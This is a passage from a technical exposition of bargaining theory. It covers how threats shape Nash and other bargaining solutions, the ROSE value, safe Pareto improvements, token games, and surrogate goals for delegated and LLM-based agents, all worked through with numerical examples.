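The parties must also make compatible demands, and threats add to the many equilibria of the demand game. In the running example, A gets between 4 and 10 units in the efficient equilibria without threats. With both threats in place, the range is 4 to 16, because B would rather give up six units of its own than let the talks fail (own calculations). The threats therefore widen the range of demands that might seem reasonable and make a mismatch worse. Besides the argument from shrinking uncertainty, Nash suggested another way to single out one equilibrium but did not pursue it. Abreu and Pearce formalise this suggestion and consider it a more solid foundation for the solution.

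Even a small chance that talks fail makes the threats wasteful. Suppose talks break down one time in ten for reasons outside either party's control, and the parties otherwise reach the deals in the table. Without threats, each can expect 4.5 units. With both threats in place, A can expect 5 and B only 3, so their total expected payoff falls from 9 to 8. A still prefers this to a world without threats, and would until the risk of breakdown reached 20% (own calculations). Below that risk, a mutual promise to make no threats would help B at A's expense, so A has no reason to agree to one. A surrogate goal might make failed talks less harmful, and this need not require A to give up its larger share.

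### Rules that reward arming less

In Nash's model, threats cost nothing if the parties reach a deal. Real threats often require an army, a legal team or a strike fund, which a party must pay for even if it never uses them. In *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006), different ways of enforcing a claim, such as arming or litigation, lead to different disagreement points and efficient frontiers. A bargaining rule can then affect how much there is to divide as well as who gets it.

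*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties with claims to the same land. Each also has land of its own and a fixed amount of human capital, which it can turn into guns or labour. Labour and land together produce a consumption good. If the parties fight, the winner takes all the contested land, and a party's chance of winning rises with its own guns and falls with the other's.

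The parties first choose their guns, then divide the land according to a rule they both know in advance. They have reason to divide it peacefully because each extra piece of land adds less output than the one before, so a party would prefer half the land for certain to an even chance of all or nothing. The guns still matter because they determine what each party could expect from a fight, and because the resources spent on them are gone.

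Anbarci and colleagues compare the egalitarian solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the equal sacrifice solution. The last of these picks the efficient outcome at which both parties fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount,

e_A − a = e_B − b.

The disagreement point does not appear in this formula, but it affects the division indirectly because a party's ideal payoff depends on the least the other would accept.

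If the parties have equal land and equal human capital, they buy the most guns under the egalitarian solution, fewer under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the contested land under all three rules, so the guns give neither an advantage, and both are best off under equal sacrifice because it leaves the most labour for production. In an ordinary bargaining problem, by contrast, a change from one efficient rule to another always hurts somebody.

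The difference arises from who bears the cost of a gun. Under the egalitarian solution, a gun reduces the surplus that the parties share, so the buyer passes part of its cost on to the other party but alone benefits from the stronger claim. Under equal sacrifice, the gun directly lowers the buyer's own ideal payoff, which counts against the buyer in the division. The gun also makes the other party willing to accept less land, but this raises the buyer's ideal payoff only slightly, because extra land adds little output when the buyer's share is already large. The incentive under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a weighted average of the other two.

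This mechanism depends on diminishing returns, which the running example does not have. The table compares the rules when only A threatens and the disagreement point moves to (−1, −4). The last two columns differ in whether B can pay A more than the ten units on the table (own calculations):

| Rule | No threat | A threatens, B can pay extra | A threatens, B cannot pay extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5, 5 | 6.5, 3.5 | 6.5, 3.5 |
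| Egalitarian | 5, 5 | 6.5, 3.5 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.25, 3.75 | 8, 2 | 6.86, 3.14 |
| Equal sacrifice | 7, 3 | 9, 1 | 7, 3 |

Equal sacrifice gives A no reason to threaten if B cannot pay extra, because A's ideal payoff is 10 with or without the threat. If B can pay extra, the threat raises A's ideal payoff by the full four units of harm, and equal sacrifice rewards the threat more than any of the other rules. The ranking that Anbarci and colleagues found therefore holds for disputes like theirs but not in general.

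The ranking of the rules also weakens when the parties differ. In numerical work, Anbarci and colleagues found that differences in resources or technology can leave no rule that is best for both parties, but only when those differences are large. They did not derive results for the Nash solution, which is hard to compare algebraically with the others, but in simulations it behaved most like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a later extension, adds gains from trade to the model and reports that if these gains are large, either the egalitarian or the equal sacrifice solution can support peace without arms, whereas Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

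Anbarci and colleagues interpret a rule that gives little weight to threats as a norm. They suggest that diplomats who call threats unacceptable while their countries keep arming may be helping to maintain this norm, whatever their motives. Their model assumes that the norm holds once both sides have armed. At that point, a party with more guns than its neighbour would do better under a rule that gives more weight to the threat point, but the model gives it no way to insist on one.

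### Letting the rule choose the disagreement outcome

If threats pay because the parties choose the disagreement point, one response is to have the bargaining rule set it instead. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, studies bargaining problems without a given disagreement point, where a rule determines both the solution and a reference point. He shows that only one such rule satisfies extended versions of Nash's axioms, and that it selects the solution and reference point that jointly maximise the product of the parties' gains.

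The rule still favours reference points that are bad for both parties, because the product is larger when they have more to gain. Among the four failure outcomes in the earlier table, (0, 0) allows a product of up to 25, each one-sided threat up to 56.25, and (−4, −6) up to 100. The reference point would therefore be mutual harm, (−4, −6), and the deal would be (6, 4), as in Nash's threat model (own calculations).

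*Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2012) extends the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the same framework. The extended solution also assigns a compromise and a disagreement outcome to each problem, and for a large class of problems it picks only one such pair. The disagreement outcome can serve as a reference point for judging the compromise. In an earlier version of the paper, Bozbay and colleagues interpreted the disagreement outcome as what happens if somebody refuses the compromise.

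Under that interpretation, the parties need some way to bring about the chosen outcome after a refusal. They must also give up control over their own actions in that case, which is a large concession for a party with a strong threat. A party can still influence the problem the rule applies to, because a new weapon adds outcomes to the set. Bozbay and colleagues offer a theory of how to bargain when nobody has specified what happens if talks fail. They do not claim that it removes the advantage of being able to do harm.

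### Fallback points and the ROSE value

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor tries to find bargaining rules that reward threats less. In Diffractor's description of the solution for games with side payments, each party names a fallback strategy, the two strategies determine the disagreement point, and the parties split the gain over that point. The post looks for "kinder fallback points" than the ones parties would choose to improve their bargaining position.

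One candidate for the fallback is an equilibrium of the game the parties would play if talks failed. In the running example, striking lowers A's own payoff by 1 and retaliating lowers B's own payoff by 2, whatever the other does. If each party maximized its own payoff, neither would harm the other. The fallback would be (0, 0) and the deal (5, 5), so threats that a party would not want to carry out would have no effect.

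But some games, like the seaway dispute, have several equilibria, and the parties then have to agree on which one is the fallback. The deal can also change abruptly when preferences change slightly. Suppose A came to enjoy the strike, gaining 0.01 units from it instead of losing one. The fallback would change to (0.01, −4) and the deal to about (7, 3). If A instead lost 0.01 units, the deal would still be (5, 5) (own calculations). A party would therefore profit from developing, or pretending to have, a slight taste for harming the other.

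In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, which avoids this jump. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two parties who can make side payments, it imagines a coin toss that decides who moves first. The first party, say A, chooses an action, knowing that B would respond with whatever is best for B. A then pays B just enough to make it choose the response with the highest total payoff instead. The most that A can obtain in this way is

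S_A = the largest possible value of (the highest total B could bring about − the highest payoff B could secure for itself),

where A chooses the action that makes this difference as large as possible. B's figure, S_B, follows in the same way when B moves first. The ROSE value averages the results of the two orders and gives A half of T + S_A − S_B. Nash's threat model gives A half of T + v, so the difference between two extractable surpluses has taken the place of the value of a fight.

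An example shows why this discourages threats. Suppose B can work with A, which produces ten units that all go to A unless A gives B a share, or pursue a project worth 2 units to B and nothing to A. A can offer B slightly more than 2 units to work with it, so S_A is 8. If A also strikes whatever B does, with the same losses as before, the total falls from 10 to 5 and B's best payoff falls from 2 to −2, so S_A falls to 7. The harm to B lowers both numbers equally, so S_A falls only by what A itself loses by striking (own calculations). Diffractor proved that giving the parties the power to destroy each other's payoffs in this unconditional way never changes the ROSE value.

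Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still work. If A strikes only when B pursues its own project, the total from working together remains 10, but B's best payoff without a bribe is now 0, so S_A rises to 10. S_B is 2 either way, so the ROSE value moves from (8, 2) to (9, 1). It would move no further if the strike reduced B's payoff by 100 units instead of 4 (own calculations). A's gain from the threat is therefore limited by what A can get out of B's cooperation, whereas in Nash's model it grows with the harm A can do.

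The ROSE value also applies to bargaining problems with a fixed disagreement point, where it is closely related to equal sacrifice. On a straight frontier with a one-for-one exchange, as in the running example, the two give the same result, so the bottom row of the table above also shows the ROSE results (own calculation). The disagreement point's only effect is to limit how much each party can ask for before the other walks away. When the frontier is curved, there can be several ROSE points, and the parties then have to bargain over which to choose.

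The theory is still incomplete. For the special case in which one party acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor has proved that the ROSE value is the only rule with a short list of desirable properties, including resistance to threats. The corresponding argument for two active parties relies on assumptions that Diffractor does not find fully satisfying. No one has proved that a ROSE solution always exists when side payments are impossible.

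A more basic drawback is that the rule can treat a refusal to help much like a threat. Under it, a baker who would otherwise throw a loaf away gets one cent for it, however much the customer wants it. In the example above, B makes ten units possible but gets 2, the same as it could have had without A. Nash's model gives B 6 units if neither party can strike, because B can credibly withhold its cooperation, and still gives it 4.5 if A can strike (own calculations). B would therefore prefer Nash's rule, even when A can strike, to the protection of the ROSE value.

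## How a safe Pareto improvement is built

Rules such as the ROSE value weaken threats by changing who gets what, so a party with a strong threat has a reason to reject them. An SPI leaves the contest between the parties unchanged and improves some of the results. It is hard to show that a change does this in every case, because the parties do not know how their delegates would play the old game or the new one.

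### The definition

Oesterheld and Conitzer begin with a default game G, which the parties would normally hand to their delegates. Π(G) stands for the unknown outcome that the delegates would reach. The parties can also tell their delegates to play a different game G′, which may leave out some of the actions in G and attach new payoffs to what remains. G′ is an SPI on G if

u_i(Π(G′)) ≥ u_i(Π(G)) for every party i, with certainty.

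Both sides use u_i, the payoffs that party i itself attaches to the outcomes. The payoffs in the instructions only guide the delegates' choices. Aliceland still counts an unarmed stand-off as a minor nuisance, even though it tells Alice to treat one like a war. The SPI is strict if at least one party has some chance of doing better.

The words "with certainty" exclude most ordinary compromises. An agreement on a single outcome is an SPI only if everyone likes it at least as much as every outcome that might otherwise occur. In the seaway dispute, an agreement that both countries make announcements would give each of them 2. That is far better than war, but a country that would have prevailed by default would get 2 instead of 5. To be an SPI, a single outcome would have to give each country at least 5, a total of 10, and only 7 is available.

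The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so capable delegates would certainly defect. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so telling both delegates to cooperate is an SPI. When the parties cannot foresee who would give way, they usually need an SPI whose result still depends on how the delegates play. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the definition to any change in the parties' strategies that carries the same guarantee.

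### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their formal version of the desert dispute the Demand Game. If both arm and only one makes a demand, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both arm and refrain, each gets 1. If both make armed demands, each loses W in the war. The size of W does not matter to the argument, which has three steps:

1. Remove the dominated actions. Arming strictly dominates not arming, which leaves an armed demand and armed restraint.
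2. Match what remains to a harmless copy. The new instructions allow only the unarmed actions and give them the payoffs of the armed versions, including −W for two demands. For the delegates, only the names have changed.
3. Compare the outcomes one by one, using the countries' real payoffs.

| Default outcome | Payoffs | Outcome under the new instructions | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands, unarmed | 2, 0 |
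| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands, unarmed | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain, unarmed | 1, 1 |
| Both demand and go to war | −W, −W | Unarmed stand-off | efficient, and better than war for both |

No row leaves either country worse off, so the new instructions are an SPI. They are a strict SPI if the default carries any risk of war.

Each row is what Oesterheld and Conitzer call an outcome correspondence, a claim that if the delegates would reach a given outcome in one game, they would reach a particular outcome, or one of several, in another. One can chain such claims, as the argument above does in going from the full game to the reduced game and then to the unarmed copy. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that G′ is an SPI on G exactly when some correspondence from G to G′ never lowers a party's payoff. To find an SPI, one therefore has to know something about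 how the delegates' behaviour in one game relates to their behaviour in another.

### Two assumptions about the delegates

Step 1 relies on the dominance assumption that delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action does not change how they play the rest of the game. One can then keep removing dominated actions until none remain. A delegate who favoured an action because it dominated many others would violate this assumption. The assumption also becomes implausible if the delegates can make their own commitments or play the game repeatedly.

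Game theorists sometimes discard weakly dominated actions too, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer could not extend their assumption to these actions, because the result may depend on the order of removal. In some games, one order leaves a single outcome and another order leaves a different one. The extended assumption would then rule out every outcome the delegates could reach.

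Step 2 relies on an isomorphism assumption, which is that delegates play isomorphic games alike once they have set aside the dominated actions. Two games are isomorphic if one can pair up their actions so that each party's payoffs in one game are its payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The number and the constant may differ between parties but must be the same for all outcomes.

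Some pairs of games match in more than one way. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors matches itself both with its moves unchanged and with rock relabeled as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock. Play can't follow both matchings, because a delegate would have to play rock and paper at once. The assumption therefore requires only that play follow one of the possible matchings. The parties need not know which one, because all of them have the same effect on payoffs.

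A common objection is that names and context do influence play. Thomas Schelling called an option a focal point if people settle on it because it stands out, even though the payoffs do not favour it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of a game could include such context, so that games with different contexts would not count as the same. This answers the objection, but the assumption then applies to fewer games. If Alice's commission finds an unarmed demand less dishonourable than an armed one, the assumption does not apply to the Demand Game unless the instructions make up for the difference.

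The two assumptions are consistent with each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate owns a book that lists every game without dominated actions, counting games that differ only in names or scale as one, and recommends an action for each. A delegate removes the dominated actions from the game at hand, finds the matching page and follows the recommendation. Delegates who do this satisfy both assumptions. Alice and Bob may own different books, and both books may recommend a demand in the Demand Game. The assumptions require delegates to treat similar games similarly, but not to be good at avoiding conflict.

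### Who has to commit

Oesterheld and Conitzer make each party's instructions conditional on the other's by having the parties submit computer programs that can read each other. A suitable program plays G′ if the other program is identical to it and makes an armed demand otherwise. When both countries submit this program and their delegates are minimally rational, neither country gains by switching to another. Every SPI can be an equilibrium of this kind if the default gives each party at least the lowest payoff a hostile opponent could hold it to.

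Some SPIs need a commitment from only one party. In another example, two players each deploy a robot. The robots choose between two projects, work best if they choose the same one, and share a resource. Robot 1 does better by stealing from the resource, no matter what Robot 2 does, so Robot 2 guards it, which leaves both players worse off. If Player 1 forbids its robot to steal, Robot 2 has no reason to guard the resource.

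The ban also changes how much Player 1 gains from each project, so Player 2 might worry that the robots will now settle on the project it likes less. Player 1 therefore also tells its robot to value the results as if the stealing and guarding had continued: 4 if both work on Project 1, 2 if both work on Project 2, and 1 if they work on different projects. The choice between projects then has the same structure as before, and both players avoid the losses from the conflict over the resource.

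Player 1 could instead ignore the default and make whatever commitment suits it best, expecting Player 2 to adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that this is always wise, because Player 2 might retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In theory the responder should accept even a tiny share, but people often end up with an equal split. An SPI leaves neither player worse off than the default, so a player who judges commitments against the default has no reason to retaliate.

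### How hard it is to find one

Finding an SPI of the kind used in the Demand Game is NP-complete, even with two parties. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Removing the dominated actions is easy. The harder step is to match each remaining action to an action of the original game so that every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for everybody, and a matching that improves one outcome can worsen another. In the Demand Game, each country has two remaining actions out of four, which allows 144 matchings. If each country had ten remaining actions out of twenty, there would be about 4.5 × 10²³ (own calculations). Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the problem stays manageable as long as few actions remain.

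The difficulty disappears if the parties can replace outcomes freely. They might tell the delegates to play the armed part of the Demand Game with symbolic moves, then carry out the result, except that if both delegates demand, both countries refrain and get (1, 1). The delegates' instructions still assign −W to two demands. A strict SPI now exists only if at least one outcome that the delegates might reach is inefficient. Replacing that outcome with a Pareto improvement and leaving the others alone gives a strict SPI. An algorithm can check the outcomes for efficiency in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game.

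Free replacement requires more coordination, because the delegates must first reveal their symbolic moves and then act together. It must also leave the payoffs of the other outcomes unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this condition may fail in Chicken. If drivers earn admiration by accepting a grave risk, a driver who wins under an agreement that prevents crashes may not earn any.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) generalise the framework. The person choosing between games can be an outsider with any preferences, such as an auction designer, and can hold any beliefs about how the outcomes of different games correspond. One game is a safe improvement on another if the chooser likes its outcome at least as much under every pattern of play that fits those beliefs. With arbitrary beliefs, checking this for two games from a given list is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample is easy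 to verify, but no fast general method is known for ruling out all counterexamples. If the beliefs come only from the dominance and isomorphism assumptions, repeatedly chaining and combining correspondences finds every safe improvement on the list in polynomial time. The earlier hardness result still holds, because parties who can write any instructions choose from too many games to list.

### Token games

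In the Demand Game, the delegates care about a loss that the countries would not suffer. Each country has to convince the other that its delegate has these altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this is impossible if the parties make the decisions in their own minds, so they look for commitments that outsiders can verify afterwards by watching what the parties do. The simplest is a promise not to use certain actions, but finding an SPI of this kind is again NP-complete.

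Parties can also build a safe Pareto improvement with a token game. Each party writes a symbolic move on paper, and both reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have meaning only because the parties have already committed to a real joint action for each combination. They can randomize the joint action using a public source of random numbers.

Because the parties play the token game themselves, its real payoffs must have the same structure as those of the original game. For the seaway dispute, Sauerberg and Oesterheld convert each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. A country that prevails still gets 5, but the one that yields gets 2 instead of 0, and if both make announcements, each gets 3.2 instead of 2. The extra payoff comes from actions that neither country would take by default. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the country using its navy gets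 8 and the other gets −1. Assigning the navy role to Country 1 with probability 2/3, and to Country 2 otherwise, gives them average payoffs of 5 and 2 respectively.

By the same formula, the payoff from a clash of navies should go from −10 to −4. The paper gives −5.5, which does not fit the formula. The countries can produce −4 by fighting with probability one half and making two announcements otherwise (own calculations). They need this risk of war because a much milder clash would make the aggressive token a safer choice than sending the navy used to be.

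### Chicken with Concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the parties pay each other. Their example is a version of Chicken in which Player 2 has a third action, Concede:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

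Swerving always gives Player 2 more than conceding does, so Player 2 never concedes by default. The action is still useful, because it yields a total of 8, whereas the other outcomes yield at most 6. The token game converts every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| Moves | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
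| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

Every token outcome is at least as good for both players as its counterpart, and the choice they face has the same structure. For instance, in the equilibrium where the players randomize, each dares with probability 1/6 in both games. I calculated both this figure and the crash probability.

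The size of the gain depends on what would have happened by default. A player who would have received 5 gains nothing, and each player gains 7 if both would have dared. A clash is still by far the worst outcome, and no token game that treats the players alike can raise its payoff above −2. A multiplier below 0.5 would make the clash milder, but the players would then have to reduce the winner's 5 or find more than 8 units in total (own calculations).

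### Why efficient outcomes cannot move

An SPI must not make anyone worse off, so it cannot change the payoffs of an outcome that is already efficient among everything the parties can bring about. The Demand Game still allowed an SPI because the countries could improve the clash and leave the other outcomes unchanged. The delegates' instructions kept the old penalty.

In a token game, the players themselves experience the new payoffs, and a single formula mv + b, with m positive, must convert every payoff v of a given player. If the formula leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged, since only one straight line passes through two points. In Chicken without Concede, both (5, 1) and (1, 5) are efficient, so each player's payoffs of 5 and 1 must stay the same. The −9 for a crash must then stay the same too, so no SPI exists unless the players have further means.

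A single efficient outcome can also prevent any change to a party's payoffs. This happens when the outcome gives the party a payoff between its best and worst, because a formula that keeps that payoff fixed and raises the lower ones also reduces the higher ones. If the fixed payoff is the party's highest, the formula can raise all the others towards it.

The same obstacle arises in the running example. Suppose A chooses between demanding 7 and 5, and B between demanding 5 and 3. If A demands 7 and B demands 5, the outcome is (0, 0). An ordinary token game cannot improve on this, because (7, 3) and (5, 5) are both efficient (own analysis). A and B would need delegates with altered goals, or a credible way to show what they would have done by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that with the latter, parties can improve on any inefficient outcome that might occur.

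### Burning utility, payments and outside bettors

The 2026 paper adds three kinds of commitment to token games. One is to burn utility, where a party destroys part of its own payoff. This can help because the formula sometimes requires a combination of payoffs that can't be achieved otherwise, since one party's payoff is too low.

Chicken with Concede is an example if the players cannot pay each other. Of the four possible default outcomes, only (1, 5) is efficient. Player 1 gets more than 1 in some of the other outcomes and less in others, so all of Player 1's payoffs must stay the same. Player 2's payoffs could move towards 5, but after a clash Player 2 would have to get more than −9 while Player 1 got exactly −9. No combination of actions achieves this, because anything other than a certain crash gives Player 1 more than −9. If Player 1 can burn the excess, SPIs become possible, including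 one that leaves Player 1 at −9 after a clash and raises Player 2 from −9 to −5 (own calculations).

Player 1 gains nothing from this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that if a two-party game has no ordinary token SPI, burning utility cannot produce an SPI that benefits both parties. A party with nothing to gain may not want to take part.

Payments help more, and made token SPIs about five times as common in randomly generated games. If the parties can transfer utility without loss, only the outcomes with the highest total must stay fixed. Payments can help even if the game has no dominated actions. Suppose Player 2 cannot concede and Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone. Then only (6, 1) has the highest total, 7. Replacing each of Player 1's payoffs v with 0.8v + 1.2 keeps the 6 and raises the rest, for example from −9 to −6 for a clash. Player 2's payoffs stay the same.

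In ordinary Chicken, where a player who dares alone gets 5, every outcome except the crash yields a total of 6. Payments between the players cannot help, but an outside bettor can. The players commit that if both choose the daring token, they will in fact both swerve and pay 24 units to whoever holds a security. Swerving earns them 6 together, so they end up with −18, or −9 each, as in a crash. Before playing, they sell the security and split the price. A buyer who thinks that each player dares independently with probability 1/6 values it at 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. At that price, each player gains a third of a unit in every case. Nobody crashes, and the players have as much reason as before to avoid both choosing the daring token.

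This scheme requires that the players make no other commitments before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by promising to dare more often. The buyer must have no influence on the game, and the price must stay hidden until the players have moved, because seeing it might change their beliefs about each other. The buyer takes an ordinary gamble and may lose money. If these conditions hold and the buyer considers every remaining outcome possible, the method fails only when all of those outcomes already yield the highest total.

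### The assumptions and the bargaining axioms

The dominance and isomorphism assumptions play much the same role for SPIs as axioms do for bargaining solutions (own analysis, here and below). Scale invariance, IIA and monotonicity each relate the solution of one bargaining problem to that of another, just as the two assumptions relate play in one game to play in another. The bargaining proofs also use symmetry and efficiency, which determine the solution of one simple problem, such as Nash's triangle. The other axioms then extend that solution to every problem. The argument for an SPI has no such starting point. It relates the outcomes of two games without determining either, so it can show an improvement without specifying a division.

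The isomorphism assumption has a close parallel in scale invariance. Take the version of Chicken in which Player 1 gets 6 for daring alone, and treat it as a bargaining problem in which the players can agree on any mixture of outcomes and crash if they fail to agree. The token game multiplies Player 1's payoffs by 0.8 and adds 1.2. If the solution is scale invariant, Player 1's share changes by the same formula and Player 2's stays the same (own calculations):

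| Rule | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4.75, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 3.69, 2.85 | 4.15, 2.85 |
| Egalitarian | 3.22, 3.22 | 5, 2 |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions pass this test, but the egalitarian solution fails it, and Player 2 loses more than a third of its payoff. Delegates who settled their dispute by the egalitarian rule would violate the isomorphism assumption, and the token game would not be a safe improvement for Player 2.

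The isomorphism assumption is also more demanding than scale invariance in one respect. For Nash, rescaling only described the same situation in different numbers, but a token game changes the situation itself, because a clash in which Player 1 loses six units is less harmful than one in which it loses nine. A player who weighs only its own prospects has no reason to behave differently, but one who compares its own gain with the other player's might.

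Ignoring dominated actions has no parallel in the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In Chicken with Concede, suppose again that the players crash if they fail to agree, so the disagreement point is (−9, −9). Without Concede, all three rules pick (3, 3). Concede adds the outcome (8, 0), and the efficient outcomes then form the straight line from (1, 5) to (8, 0) (own calculations):

| Rule | Without Concede | With Concede |
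|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3, 3 | 5.8, 1.57 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 3, 3 | 4.75, 2.32 |
| Egalitarian | 3, 3 | 3.33, 3.33 |

The Nash solution moves in Player 1's favour because Player 1 now gains 1.4 units, instead of one, for each unit Player 2 gives up. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves because Player 1's maximum payoff rises from 5 to 8, while Player 2's stays at 5. Under both rules, Player 2 loses from having an action it would never choose on its own. IIA does not prevent this because it applies only if the solution of the larger problem is still available in the smaller one, and the players cannot reach (5.8, 1.57) without Concede.

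The difference comes from who makes the choice. In the game, Player 2 alone decides whether to concede, and it never does. In a bargaining problem, the players decide together, so Player 1 can press for an agreement that includes conceding. The token game also uses Concede, in three of its four cases, but Player 1's payments ensure that Player 2 never gets less than it would have by default.

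## Bargaining as before, with a less harmful outcome if talks fail

In the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the disagreement point is what the parties get if talks fail. It also shapes the deal, because both solutions measure the parties' gains from it. Negotiators normally worry about a breakdown because of the harm it would do, but it affects the deal only through how they treat it when they make their demands. If they can commit to bargain as if a breakdown were still as harmful as before, an SPI can make a breakdown less harmful without changing the deal.

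Take A's threat to cut off B's supplies, which moves the disagreement point in the running example from (0, 0) to (−1, −4) and the Nash solution from (5, 5) to (6.5, 3.5). Suppose that talks fail one time in five and otherwise end in the Nash solution. The table compares three arrangements (own calculations):

| | Deal (four times in five) | Failure (one time in five) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
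| **A's threat stands** | 6.5, 3.5 | −1, −4 | 5, 2 |
| **Failure does no harm, but both bargain as if the threat stood** | 6.5, 3.5 | 0, 0 | 5.2, 2.8 |
| **A gives up the threat** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The arrangement in the middle row is an SPI on the one above it, because both parties do better when talks fail and equally well when they succeed. Giving up the threat would also raise the parties' combined average from 7 to 8. But A would lose a unit on average, so it would refuse. It would accept only if talks failed more than 60% of the time (own calculation).

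B could offer to pay A to drop the threat. With these figures, any payment between 1 and 2 units would leave both better off than under the threat. But the parties would have to agree on the figures. If A expected talks always to succeed, it would want at least 1.5 units (own calculations). If B thought A was bluffing, it would offer nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that asking the parties what they expect may not help, because each has a reason to misstate it. The SPI requires no such estimate, because making failure less harmful helps both parties whatever the failure rate and the deal, provided their demands stay the same.

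The size of the benefit depends on how often talks fail. If they fail with probability q, A gains q units on average and B gains 4q (own calculation). If talks never fail, as in Nash's threat model, the SPI adds nothing. But even very capable parties may fail to agree. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit before either sees what the other has done. They could promise to back down if the demands are incompatible, but each might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

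### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal changes what the target's delegate cares about, so that bargaining goes as before but failed talks do less harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, who leaves some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market, as he would have before. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob is unharmed.

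For this to work, the target must respond to the new threat as it would to the old one, which DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. A surrogate threat is a threat to do something that is bad for the threatener but does not harm what the target originally cared about. A target's policy is concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real threat that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. A rule for responding to threats is enough, so the target need not change its values in general.

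The small difference in losses is meant to give the threatener a reason to choose the harmless threat. Suppose A threatens to destroy one unit of its own instead of threatening to cut off B's supplies. If B's delegate treats this threat like the old one, the deals stay at (6.5, 3.5), but a failure now leads to (−1, 0), because A still loses one unit by carrying out its threat. On average, the parties get (5, 2.8), so B gets the whole benefit and A is as well off as before (own calculation). Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent cares equally about both threats, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one and may still make the harmful one.

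If destroying 0.9 units were enough, A would average 5.02 and have a weak reason to switch, because its chance of success would be the same and it would lose less if talks failed. Suppose talks fail only when B's delegate refuses to give in, so the delegate gives in 80% of the time by default. If it gave in to the surrogate threat only 79% of the time, A would average 4.95 and return to the real threat. Even if A lost nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat, it would prefer the real one if the delegate gave in to the surrogate less than 77% of the time (own calculations). A gains mainly from the deal, so a slightly lower chance of getting it outweighs most of the possible reduction in A's losses from a failed threat.

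Another way to make A switch is to have B's delegate give in less often to real threats. Oesterheld and colleagues see a drawback in this, because a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal would face a target that bargains differently from before, which might make matters worse.

### What it costs to attract the threat

Making the surrogate threat cheaper for the threatener can also change the deal. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this with Nash's solution. Carrying out the threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and a number k between 0 and 1 represents how credible the threat is. The disagreement point is then −kT for the target and −kC for the threatener. If the target pays R to settle, the Nash solution maximises

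(kT − R) × (kC + R),

which gives R = k(T − C)/2 (own derivation). With k = 1, this is the formula for the gain from a threat given earlier. The less it costs to carry out the threat, the more the target pays. The paper itself calls it "debatable what the right disagreement point is", because a threat of uncertain credibility does not determine what will happen if talks fail.

In the running example, a surrogate threat that reduces A's payoff by 0.5 units instead of 1 moves the deal to (6.75, 3.25). B now averages 2.6, which is more than the original 2 but less than the 2.8 it would average if the deal had not changed. B also gets 0.25 units less whenever talks succeed, so the change is no longer safe in every case (own calculations). DiGiovanni describes a surrogate goal as an approximate SPI because the threatener may raise its demands slightly, in line with what it saves.

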